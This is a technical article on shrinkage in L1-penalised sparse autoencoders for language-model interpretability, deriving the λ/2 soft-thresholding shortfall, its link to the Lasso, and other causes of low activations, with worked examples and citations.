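# Shrinkage in L1-Penalised Sparse Autoencoders

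## Sparse autoencoders and the L1 penalty

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity, a long list of numbers, as a sum of a few components from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each component stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic text or the Golden Gate Bridge. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its outputs. In the version that became standard in 2023, a term in the training loss called the L1 penalty keeps the number of components in each sum small. The penalty also makes those components too weak, an error called shrinkage.

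### Neurons and superposition

Many neurons, each a single number in one layer of a network, are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An observer who knows this neuron is active learns very little about what the model is processing.

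One explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a concept or property that the model represents, and the hypothesis treats each one as a direction in the layer's activation space. A layer of n numbers can have only n directions at right angles to each other. But the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n, so a network can store far more than n features if their directions overlap slightly.

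When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, the features interfere with one another. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five features in a plane, whose directions form a regular pentagon with neighbours 72° apart. If two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, a measurement along the first direction gives 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, instead of 1. Errors of this size are tolerable as long as few features are present at once. Elhage and colleagues found that how many features a small network stored in two dimensions depended on how often the features were present. Given five features that were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

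It is less certain that large language models do the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still classes superposition in these models as a hypothesis. Some evidence also suggests that researchers gave up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) recommends exhausting what neurons can explain before turning to learned units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate a layer's computation, and identifies a class of learned units that each track a single neuron. However, the case for SAEs does not rest entirely on superposition. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and readable decomposition would be useful even if the hypothesis were false. Shrinkage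 does not depend on the hypothesis either, because it comes from the way the autoencoder is trained.

### The standard autoencoder

If features are directions and only a few are present at a time, the task is to find the directions and then how strongly each is present in a given input. Two groups published SAEs for language models within weeks of each other in 2023: Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, and Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The Anthropic group studied a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer model, so each input x to their autoencoder was a vector of 512 numbers. They trained it on 8 billion such vectors.

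The autoencoder has one hidden layer, whose units are called latents. There are usually many more of them than there are numbers in x; the run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4,096. The first half of the network, the encoder, gives each latent i a weight vector eᵢ and an offset cᵢ, and computes

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ).

The vector b is a learned offset that all latents share. The operation max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which gives the ReLU autoencoder its name. The result fᵢ is the latent's activation. It is positive when the sum inside the brackets is positive, and zero otherwise. The latents with positive activations on a given input form that input's support.

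The second half, the decoder, holds one vector dᵢ per latent, its decoder direction, and adds these vectors up in proportion to the activations:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ.

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of x. All the decoder directions together form the dictionary.

The size of an activation matters, as well as whether it is above zero. One latent in *Towards Monosemanticity* responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share is 25% where the latent is barely active and 98% where its activation exceeds 5. A low activation of this latent is therefore weaker evidence of Arabic than a high one, provided that the activations themselves are right.

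Training adjusts all the weights to minimise, on average over the data, the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, and the coefficient λ sets its strength. Published values of λ are not directly comparable. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the vector's 512 elements but sum the penalty, so their coefficient must be multiplied by 512 to get λ as written here. The right λ also depends on the scale of the data. Doubling the length of every input multiplies the squared error by four and the activations by two, so λ must double to keep the same balance. For this reason, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) recommends first rescaling each dataset so that its vectors have an average length of √n.

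### Why the penalty is a sum

The aim is to limit the number of active latents, which researchers call L0. They describe an autoencoder by its average L0 over inputs. In principle, a loss could add a penalty of λ for each active latent, regardless of how large its activation is.

Training cannot minimise the number of active latents directly because it relies on gradients, which measure how the loss responds to a tiny change in each weight. If an activation falls from 3 to 2.9, the count stays the same, so its gradient is zero. The count changes only when an activation reaches zero, and that change is a jump with no usable slope. Searching directly through the possible sets of active latents is also infeasible, because there are about 7 × 10⁵³ ways to choose 20 out of 4,096.

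The sum of activations is the usual substitute. Its slope is λ for every active latent, so there is always a gradient to follow, and it still drives many activations to exactly zero. With the dictionary held fixed, the problem of choosing the activations also becomes convex, as *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) explains for the general case, which means that a search cannot get stuck in a merely local optimum. (Training the whole autoencoder, dictionary included, is not convex.)

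A latent with activation 10 adds ten times as much to the L1 penalty as a latent with activation 1, although each adds one to the count of active latents. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, identify this as the drawback of the L1 penalty, because penalising magnitude as well as the number of active latents makes the reconstruction worse.

The penalty also needs a safeguard, because training could otherwise lower it without making the activations sparser. If training halved every activation and doubled the length of every decoder direction, each product fᵢdᵢ would stay the same, and so would the reconstruction and the support, but the penalty would fall by half. Repeating this step would bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder direction at 1.

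An equivalent solution leaves the lengths free and weights each activation by the length of its decoder direction, so that the penalty becomes λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖. Halving fᵢ and doubling dᵢ then leaves the penalty unchanged. Anthropic introduced this form in April 2024 and considered it the most important change to its training method since *Towards Monosemanticity*. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used it for autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. After training, one can divide each decoder direction by its length and multiply the latent's encoder weights and offset by that length, which restores unit length and leaves every reconstruction unchanged. A longer decoder direction could make up for an activation that is too low, but fixing the lengths prevents this, and the weighted penalty grows with the added length.

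### Sparsity and fidelity

A good SAE has to be sparse and reconstruct its input accurately. L0 measures sparsity. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for SAEs, recommends comparing methods at several L0 values between 20 and 200, the range in which earlier work had found the most interpretable latents.

The simplest measure of fidelity is the squared error. Its raw value depends on the scale of the data, so Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) divide it by the error from always guessing the average input in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Subtracting this ratio from 1 gives the explained variance, the share of the variation in the inputs that the reconstructions capture. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 active latents per token.

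A small squared error can still fall on something the language model needs. Loss recovered is a test of that. One runs the model with x̂ in place of x and records its average loss at predicting the next token. If B is the model's ordinary loss, A the loss with the reconstruction in place and Z the loss with x replaced by zeros, then

loss recovered = 1 − (A − B)/(Z − B).

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0%. Even a flawed reconstruction can score highly, because replacing a layer's activity with zeros can severely damage the model's predictions, so zeros are a very weak baseline. Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2% on GPT-4, yet with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute.

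Raising λ buys sparsity at the expense of fidelity. Anthropic's 2024 update gives figures for a four-layer language model, with autoencoders of 131,072 latents trained on the residual stream (the running vector to which each layer of the model adds its output):

| λ | L0 | Squared error (normalised) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

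Between the first row and the last, the number of active latents falls by almost 90% and the error grows 2.7-fold. Some of that growth is unavoidable because fewer components are describing the same vector. The remaining latents may also be too weak, which would add to the error, but figures of this kind cannot show how much each effect contributes.

Researchers usually compare training methods by their trade-off curves, which plot fidelity against L0 for a range of λ. A method is better on this measure if it reconstructs more faithfully at the same L0. Karvonen and colleagues regard a good curve as necessary but not sufficient. An infinitely wide autoencoder could in theory give every possible input its own latent, reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1, and explain nothing. L1-trained autoencoders remain a standard point of comparison for newer designs. For example, *SynthSAEBench* (2026),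 a benchmark on synthetic data, includes them and adjusts λ automatically during training to reach a chosen L0.

### Dead and dense latents

Averages such as L0 hide large differences between latents, some of which stop activating altogether. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens, and found about 2% dead in their autoencoder with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead in autoencoders trained without countermeasures. Dead latents waste computing power and worsen the reconstruction, so Bricken and colleagues periodically reset them to fit inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

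The data, as well as the penalty, can cause these deaths. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares identical autoencoders on two models. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, a language model, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure. The paper traces the difference to a few dimensions with extreme values, which can leave latents dead before training begins.

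Dense latents are active on an unusually large share of inputs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at 10% of tokens. These latents are hard to interpret from the texts that activate them, and many researchers had suspected that they were by-products of training. Sun and colleagues tested this on the activations of one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. They removed the part of the space that the dense latents covered, trained a new autoencoder on what was left, and found that hardly any dense latents formed. When they instead removed the space covered by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents formed as before. This suggests that dense latents capture something present in the model on most inputs. Sun and colleagues also matched some of them to specific signals, such as a token's position in its sentence.

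### Shrinkage

An L1 penalty tends to make a latent's activation too low, even when the latent has the right decoder direction and activates on the right inputs. This happens because lowering the activation slightly from its correct value reduces the penalty more than it increases the squared error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this systematic underestimation shrinkage. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, call it feature suppression.

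The simplest example has one feature and one latent, with the decoder direction already correct. The feature's true strength is 1 and λ = 1, which is a heavy penalty for a feature of that size. An activation of 1 would reconstruct the input perfectly, with a loss of 0 + 1 = 1. An activation of 1/2 gives a squared error of 1/4 and a penalty of 1/2, for a total loss of 3/4. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero confirms that this is the minimum, so the autoencoder reconstructs 1 as 1/2.

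## What the mathematics of the L1 penalty predicts

The feature of strength 1 that came out as 1/2 is one case of a general rule, which can be derived for a single latent in two lines of calculus. Extending the rule to several latents requires a little linear algebra, and the shrinkage then depends on how their decoder directions overlap.

### One feature

Suppose that a feature has strength g on some input, that one latent has exactly the right decoder direction, and that no other feature is present. If the latent's activation is a, the loss on this input is

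(g − a)² + λa.

The derivative with respect to a is −2(g − a) + λ, which equals zero at

a = g − λ/2.

If g is below λ/2, this formula gives a negative number. Activations cannot be negative, and the loss in this case rises as a increases from zero, so the best activation is zero.

Cutting the activation below g costs more and more accuracy the further it goes, and it stops paying once the activation has fallen λ/2 short. This shortfall does not depend on g. Strong and weak features lose the same amount, which is a much larger share of a weak one. With λ = 1:

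| True strength | Activation | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 83% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 100% |

The activations keep the order of the true strengths but distort their ratios. A strength of 10 is about 17 times a strength of 0.6, but its activation is 95 times as large.

The ReLU encoder can produce these values exactly. When b is zero, it needs encoder weights equal to the decoder direction and an offset of −λ/2, which give max(0, g − λ/2).

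How often the feature occurs makes no difference to this result. Let it be present with strength g on a fraction p of inputs and absent from the rest. Where it is absent, the latent outputs zero and adds nothing to either term, so the average loss is

p[(g − a)² + λa].

The feature's frequency, p, multiplies both the error and the penalty, so it scales the loss without moving the minimum. A feature that appears on one token in a million should therefore shrink by the same amount as one that appears on one token in a hundred. Researchers can check this prediction by refitting trained autoencoders.

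The calculation holds the shared offset b at zero, but training also adjusts b. Because b carries no penalty, the training objective is lower when b supplies a little of the feature on every input and the activation shrinks further. Minimising over both a and b gives a shrinkage of λ/(2(1 − p)) instead of λ/2. This is 0.505λ at p = 1%, a negligible change, but 0.71λ at p = 30%, so frequency should matter slightly for dense latents.

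The shortfall λ/2 is easy to misjudge from published coefficients because implementations scale the squared error differently. Many average it over the d dimensions, so their coefficient c corresponds to λ = cd, and the shortfall is cd/2. With c = 0.002, the penalty reduces every activation by about 0.51 when d = 512 and by about 4.1 when d = 4,096. Papers in the statistical tradition often halve the squared error instead, which makes the shortfall equal to the printed coefficient.

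### Soft thresholding and the Lasso

Soft thresholding subtracts a constant from a value and sets the result to zero if it is negative. Statisticians knew its effects long before anyone trained an SAE. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) introduced the Lasso ("least absolute shrinkage and selection operator"), which predicts one quantity from a weighted sum of others. It chooses the weights that minimise the squared error while keeping the sum of their absolute values under a limit, which is equivalent to adding an L1 penalty. Finding the activations that minimise an L1-trained SAE's loss on an input x is also a Lasso problem, with x as the quantity to predict, the decoder directions as the predictors and the activations as the weights, except that the weights cannot be negative. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*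 (2024) draws this connection and treats shrinkage in SAEs as the counterpart of the effect in regression.

When the predictors are at right angles to one another and have unit length, the Lasso reduces to soft thresholding of the ordinary least-squares weights. Tibshirani compares it with two older methods in this setting. Best subset selection keeps the k largest weights unchanged and drops the rest. Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights, multiplies them all by the same factor and drops none. A single multiplication would undo the shrinkage of ridge regression, but not the subtraction in soft thresholding. Repairing an SAE afterwards would require adding λ/2 back to each active latent, and this would not recover the latents that had fallen to zero.

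In regression, the L1 penalty was partly meant to cause shrinkage. Weights estimated from small, noisy samples vary a lot between samples, and pulling them towards zero can improve predictions by reducing this variance, though it adds some bias. Whether the lower variance outweighs the added bias depends on the data. In Tibshirani's simulations, the Lasso did best when there were a few moderate effects. When one of eight predictors had a large effect and the other seven had none, the median error was 0.64 for subset selection and between 0.89 and 1.26 for three versions of the Lasso. SAEs are built for something closer to this last case, with a few features clearly present and most absent. Their users also read activations as measurements, which the bias makes inaccurate.

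In a medical example from the same paper, the Lasso and subset selection picked the same three of eight clinical measures to predict the level of a blood marker in men with prostate cancer. The Lasso made their weights smaller than in the full regression, while subset selection tended to make them larger. Similarly, an SAE can activate the right latents but give them values that are too low.

### Several latents at once

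If the active decoder directions are at right angles, the squared error splits into one term per latent, and each latent follows the one-feature rule separately. A signal spread evenly over several latents therefore shrinks more as the number of latents grows. For example, when λ = 1, a signal of length 2 along one decoder direction produces an activation of 1.5. If the same signal is spread evenly over four directions, its strength along each is 1, each activation is 0.5, and the reconstruction has length 1. If it is spread evenly over sixteen directions, its strength along each is 0.5, which equals the threshold, so it disappears from the reconstruction.

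*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses an analysis of this kind to explain why latents that seem to detect reasoning may detect only its vocabulary. A recurring word such as "wait" incurs little penalty because representing it takes few latents. Anything else that distinguishes reasoning from other text may vary across many directions, and the penalty then suppresses it even if the dictionary contains all of those directions.

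Decoder directions usually overlap, since there are more of them than dimensions. Let â be the activations that would minimise the squared error alone, with the same latents active. Let G be the table of inner products between the active decoder directions, and let **1** be a list of ones. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero for each active latent i gives

dᵢ · (x − x̂) = λ/2.

In words, the reconstruction leaves the same amount of x unexplained along every active direction. Solving these equations together gives

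a = â − (λ/2) G⁻¹**1**.

When the directions are orthogonal, G is the identity matrix and every latent loses λ/2, as before. Ryan Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, derives the general version for weights of either sign. The formula applies to the latents that are active at the optimum. Their activations must all be positive, and the unexplained part of x must have a component of at most λ/2 along each inactive latent's direction. Tibshirani also proves that if the predictors are drawn from a continuous probability distribution, the solution is unique with probability one. A given input, dictionary and λ therefore normally determine one best set of activations, and so one amount of shrinkage.

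Two latents are enough to show what overlap does. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between their decoder directions, and lower both activations by δ from their least-squares values. The squared error rises by 2(1 + ρ)δ² and the penalty falls by 2λδ. The best δ is

λ / (2(1 + ρ)).

Each latent loses λ/3 at a cosine of 0.5 and λ at a cosine of −0.5. When two directions point roughly the same way, lowering both activations removes much of the same part of the reconstruction twice, so the error grows quickly. When they point in partly opposite directions, the two reductions partly cancel and the error grows more slowly. With λ = 1, two features of true strength 2 would each have an activation of 1.67 in the first case and 1 in the second.

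Shrinkage depends on the angle here because SAE training fixes λ and lets the sum of the weights adjust. In the 1996 paper, Tibshirani instead fixed the limit on that sum, which determines how much two predictors shrink in total. This is why they shrink by the same amount whatever their correlation.

With three or more latents, the L1 penalty does not necessarily shrink every activation, and some can end up too high. If the first latent's decoder direction has a cosine of 0.6 with each of two others, which are at right angles to each other, the formula raises the first latent's activation by 0.36λ and lowers the other two by 0.71λ each. This happens because the first latent can replace part of both the others, and one unit of its activation replaces more than one unit of theirs in total.

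Two things do hold whatever the overlaps. The sum of the activations is always lower than the sum of the least-squares values for the same latents. And the reconstruction is always too short. To see this, take b as zero, multiply the equation for each active latent by its activation, and add up the results:

x̂ · (x − x̂) = (λ/2) Σᵢ aᵢ.

The right-hand side is positive, so part of the error points in the same direction as x̂. Stretching x̂ a little would reduce the error, and x̂ must be shorter than x. Researchers can therefore look for shrinkage by comparing the lengths of inputs and reconstructions, without knowing any feature's true strength.

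### Selection and magnitude

In the one-feature rule, λ/2 is both the strength below which a latent stays off and the amount that every active latent loses. Silencing spurious activations of strength up to 1 requires setting λ to 2, which also reduces a real feature of strength 3 to 2. For the same data and dictionary, a sparser code is therefore a more shrunken one. In Anthropic's autoencoders for a four-layer model, with λ at 2, 5 and 10, the activations would fall short by 1, 2.5 and 5 if the decoder directions were at right angles. The average share lost may rise less steeply than these amounts, because a larger λ also removes the weakest latents from the average.

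Rajamanoharan and colleagues distinguish two roles of the encoder's output, detecting which features are present and estimating how strong they are. Detection needs some sparsity penalty, because otherwise too many latents would be active, but in estimation the penalty only introduces bias.

A penalty on the number of active latents would not cause shrinkage, though gradients cannot minimise it directly. If each active latent adds a fixed penalty κ to the loss, lowering its activation below g only increases the reconstruction error. The choice is therefore between a = g, with a loss of κ, and a = 0, with a loss of g². The latent stays on when g exceeds √κ. Setting κ = λ²/4 gives the same threshold as the L1 penalty, λ/2, but without shrinking activations above it. A penalty can therefore select latents without shrinking them. The L1 penalty causes shrinkage because its slope is the same at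 every activation. Concave penalties aim to avoid this by flattening out as activations grow.

### Effects on decoder directions

The L1 penalty can distort the decoder directions as well as the activations. If two orthogonal features always occur together, each at strength 1, a perfect reconstruction with a separate latent for each needs two activations of 1, giving a penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between them also reconstructs the input perfectly, with one activation of √2 and a penalty of √2λ, or about 1.41λ. The merged latent still has the lower total loss when the activations are chosen to minimise it. With λ = 1, that loss is about 1.16, compared with 1.5 for the separate latents.

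The L1 penalty pulls the decoder directions of two features together even if the features sometimes occur alone, and not only if they always occur together, in which case they could be considered one feature because the data cannot distinguish them. If the dictionary has room for only two latents, turning each decoder direction towards the other by a small angle lowers the loss on inputs with both features by an amount proportional to the angle. On inputs with one feature, it raises the loss by an amount proportional to the square of the angle, which is far smaller when the angle is small. Some tilt therefore always lowers the average loss, as long as the features sometimes coincide and λ is small enough for the latents to stay active. If both features are present on 20% of inputs and only one on the other 80%, then with λ = 0.2 each direction tilts by about 2.5°. This error is small, but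 it grows with λ and with how often the features coincide.

If a vector is built from unit directions that all lie at an angle θ from it, their activations must add up to the vector's length divided by cos θ. This sum grows with θ, so the L1 penalty favours decoder directions that point along vectors common in the data, whether or not those vectors are single features.

The same pressure that merges two features can also help by stopping one direction from being split across several latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the largest activations and normally have no penalty on magnitude. One direction accounts for more of the variation in the data than any other. Such an autoencoder can reconstruct the part of an input along that direction equally well with one aligned latent or with several partly aligned ones whose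 sideways components cancel, so different training runs can settle on different sets. The partly aligned latents need larger activations, which a magnitude penalty discourages. On GPT-2, adding this penalty made latents from runs with different random seeds more alike, even in the components of their decoder directions outside the dominant one.

Correcting the activations is not enough if the L1 penalty has also shifted the encoder and decoder directions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that rescaling the activations may leave those directions suboptimal.

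### What the theory leaves out

The formulas give the optimal activations for a given dictionary. A real SAE has to estimate them in one pass, with one linear map and a ReLU. This is enough for a single feature, but generally not for features with overlapping directions. The optimal activations then depend on G⁻¹, and G changes with the set of active latents, but each latent's encoder weights stay the same whichever other latents are active.

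*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a standard algorithm for the Lasso that repeatedly adjusts the coefficients to reduce the error and then applies soft thresholding, an operation that closely resembles a ReLU with an offset. A standard encoder can perform only about one such round. Suppose that two decoder directions have a cosine of 0.5, that λ = 1, and that only the first feature is present, at strength 2. One round, starting from zero and using the decoder directions as encoder weights, gives activations of 1.5 and 0.5, whereas the optimum is 1.5 and 0. Later rounds would set the second activation to zero, because the first latent already explains the input. A trained encoder can adjust its weights and offsets to avoid this particular mistake, but the adjustment also affects all other inputs.

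*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) calls the difference between the encoder's activations and the optimal ones the amortisation gap, and describes it as largest when features are correlated or form hierarchies. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap vanishes only if the encoder is sufficiently expressive and well trained. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) attributes the gap to the encoder's form, which is too simple to recover many sparse activations from far fewer dimensions. The resulting errors can make activations too high or too low, and interference between features can lower an activation even without a penalty.

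Strong overlap between active decoder directions makes the encoder's task harder still. When the directions are nearly parallel, G is nearly singular, and a small change in the input can produce a large change in the optimal activations. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that a shallow encoder cannot reproduce such large changes, and that training therefore pushes the unstable latents below the ReLU's threshold, where they die. If they are right, the L1 penalty contributes to dead latents through this instability as well as by zeroing any feature weaker than λ/2.

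The theory also assumes a fixed dictionary, whereas training learns the dictionary and encoder together. Changing a decoder direction changes G, and therefore how much each latent shrinks. The joint problem is not convex, so training may settle on a dictionary that does not minimise the training loss. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) addresses part of this difficulty by dropping the encoder and studying which dictionaries are optimal under the L1 objective. Its idealised problem matches that of a standard SAE in some cases, such as when the decoder directions are orthogonal, which is also when each latent shrinks by exactly λ/2. A trained SAE has thousands of overlapping directions, so λ/2 is better treated as an estimate of the typical shrinkage than as a correction to add to any particular activation.

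## Low activations with causes other than the penalty

An activation can be too low even when λ is zero. Features can cancel one another before they reach the autoencoder, noise can flatten the encoder's response, a ReLU's offset can reduce genuine activations, and one latent can absorb part of another's direction. Researchers who attribute these low activations to the L1 penalty may choose a remedy that has no effect.

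### Features that cancel

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse an autoencoder whose loss is the squared error alone. They assume superposition and ask whether the latents recover the features' true strengths.

Their first example has three features in two dimensions. One feature has the first dimension to itself, and the other two share the second dimension, pointing in opposite directions. If the true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the input is

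x = (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2).

Suppose the autoencoder has one latent per feature, each with the correct direction. Before the ReLU, the latents have values 0.5, 0.2 and −0.2. The ReLU sets the last to zero, so the activations are (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second feature was the strongest of the three, but its activation is smaller than the first's, and the third feature is lost.

Cui and colleagues call this feature shrinking, but it differs from the shrinkage that a penalty causes. The reconstruction here equals the input, so the loss is zero. True strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same input, so no encoder could distinguish the two cases. Comparing the lengths of the input and reconstruction would not detect the shrinking either.

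In their second example, the encoder causes part of the low activation. Three features point 120° apart in a plane, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The directions sum to zero, so a common 0.3 cancels and the input is the same as for strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The latents' activations are only (0.3, 0, 0), because each feature lowers the other two latents' readings by half its strength. A better inference method could recover 0.4 and 0.2 from this input. This is another case of the amortisation gap, which *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* proves arises even on solvable problems.

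The analysis assumes no offsets and tied weights, so each latent's encoder weights equal its decoder direction. Features occur independently, and those that share dimensions lie as far apart as possible. Two are opposite, three are 120° apart, and in general any two of p directions have a cosine of −1/(p − 1). Cui and colleagues conclude that the true feature directions then minimise the loss. This is right for opposite pairs, where the loss is zero. For three or more directions, their proof shows only that the errors average to zero, which does not imply that the loss is minimal. Four latents along the positive and negative axes of a plane reconstruct every point in it exactly, so they have a lower loss than the three true directions whenever the dictionary has a spare fourth latent.

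The geometry matters too. Interference lowers activations only where directions point partly away from each other, unlike those of neighbours in a pentagon.

Very sparse features avoid this problem. If only one feature is present, its own latent activates at the feature's full strength, and latents pointing away from it get negative values, which the ReLU sets to zero. Cui and colleagues prove that, in the limit of extreme sparsity, the true directions are optimal and recover every feature's strength. It is unclear how close real features come to this limit. The small network of Elhage and colleagues formed opposite pairs when each feature was present 20% of the time. At that rate, two independent opposed features interfere in one in five of each feature's appearances, compared with one in a hundred at a 1% rate.

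A standard SAE has offsets and separate encoder weights, which give it other ways to handle interference. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, break down what an active latent reads. If r is the part of x that the reconstruction misses, and the shared offset b is zero, then

fᵢ = (eᵢ · dᵢ)fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (eᵢ · dⱼ)fⱼ + cᵢ + eᵢ · r.

The terms on the right are the latent's response to its own direction, cross-talk from other active latents, its offset, and its response to the missed part. With tied weights, unit lengths and no offset, the first term equals fᵢ. If the activations are also the best possible for the active latents, the last term is zero, so the cross-talk must be zero too. If the activations vary enough, latents that are active together must then have directions at right angles. An offset, a change in the length of eᵢ, or an encoder direction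 different from dᵢ can balance the cross-talk instead. In SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, Costa and Tolooshams found that the constrained designs reduced overlap between latents active together, while the freer ones kept some. None of these changes to the encoder can restore strengths that cancelled in the input.

### Weighting the input dimensions

The remedy that Cui and colleagues propose is to give each input dimension k a weight γₖ in the squared error:

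Σₖ γₖ²(xₖ − x̂ₖ)².

The weighted loss gives larger weights to dimensions that serve few features than to dimensions that many features share. It therefore better approximates the error in estimating the features' true strengths, which cannot be measured during training. It contains no penalty, so it is unrelated to the similarly named reweighted L1 penalty, which varies λ from latent to latent.

Since the true features are unknown, Cui and colleagues mostly use a dimension's variance as a proxy for how few features it represents, and raise the variance to a power α to get the weight. They tested this on synthetic data with 200 features in 20 dimensions. When the features were not very sparse, the weighted autoencoder estimated their strengths more accurately than the unweighted one and reconstructed the inputs about equally well.

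For Pythia-160M, Cui and colleagues trained autoencoders that keep only the 32 largest activations on each input. One language model described each latent from the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which other texts would activate it. With α = 1, these predictions became more accurate in all twelve layers, by 0.8 to 6.9 percentage points (3.8 on average). With α = 0.5, the average gain was about 1.4 points, and accuracy fell slightly in two layers. They also report improvements on the larger language model Llama-3-8B and on the image network ResNet-18.

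Those scores measure whether a description predicts when a latent is active, so they are weak evidence that its activation has the right size. Only the synthetic experiment could check the size. Weighting also cannot fix the example with opposed features, because the error there is already zero in both dimensions.

### Noise in the encoder's reading

In a dictionary with thousands of directions, a latent's reading contains many small contributions from other features, some positive and some negative. Their sum behaves much like noise, and noise in a reading reduces the slope of the best-fitting line for predictions made from it. Statisticians call this effect regression dilution, and Charles Spearman described it in 1904.

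Suppose that other latents already reconstruct the interfering features, so this latent needs to supply only its own feature's strength, g. Its encoder reads g + ε, where g has variance 4 and ε is independent noise with variance 1. If we measure everything from its average and set the activation to m(g + ε), the mean squared error is

4(1 − m)² + m².

This is smallest at m = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, where the error is 0.8. A slope of 1 would give an error of 1. When the feature is 2 above its average strength, the activation is therefore only 1.6 above its own average, even though λ is zero. (For a related reason, an imperfect reconstruction is shorter than its input on average even without shrinkage.)

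Dilution around an average makes weak activations too high and strong ones too low, which compresses their range. Without an offset, the line has to pass through zero, and activations are too low on average at every feature strength. The best slope is then the mean of g² over all inputs, divided by that mean plus the noise variance. This shrinks rare features more, because the noise is present even on inputs without the feature. With a noise variance of 1, a feature of strength 10 gets a slope of 0.91 if it is present on 10% of inputs and 0.5 if it is present on 1%. The L1 penalty, by contrast, lowers the activations of rare and common features by almost the same amount.

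This result depends on the assumption that other latents reconstruct the interfering features. An autoencoder has to reconstruct all of x, including the interference. If no other latent covered the interfering features, this latent would have to reconstruct their contribution along d, and the best slope would be 1. The amount of dilution in a real SAE therefore depends on how well the rest of the dictionary reconstructs those features.

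### The ReLU's offset

A threshold can screen out much of this noise, which is why a negative offset is useful. But a ReLU encoder also subtracts the offset from genuine activations. If r is now the latent's reading before the offset, t the threshold and m the gain (a factor set by the length of the encoder weights), the activation is

max(0, m(r − t)).

The latent is active only when its reading exceeds the threshold t, and the encoder also subtracts t from the reading to get the activation's strength. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate the conflict between these two uses of t with a feature that is present half the time. The reading has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when the feature is absent, and mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 when it is present. With t = 0, readings of the feature are unchanged, but the latent is active on half of the inputs without the feature. With t = 1,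 the latent is active on only 16% of those inputs, but a typical reading of 2 when the feature is present becomes 1.

Doubling the gain corrects that typical reading and distorts the others:

| Reading | Activation, gain 1 | Activation, gain 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |

For any gain m above 1, the activation equals the reading only at r = mt/(m − 1). The activation is too low for weaker readings and too high for stronger ones.

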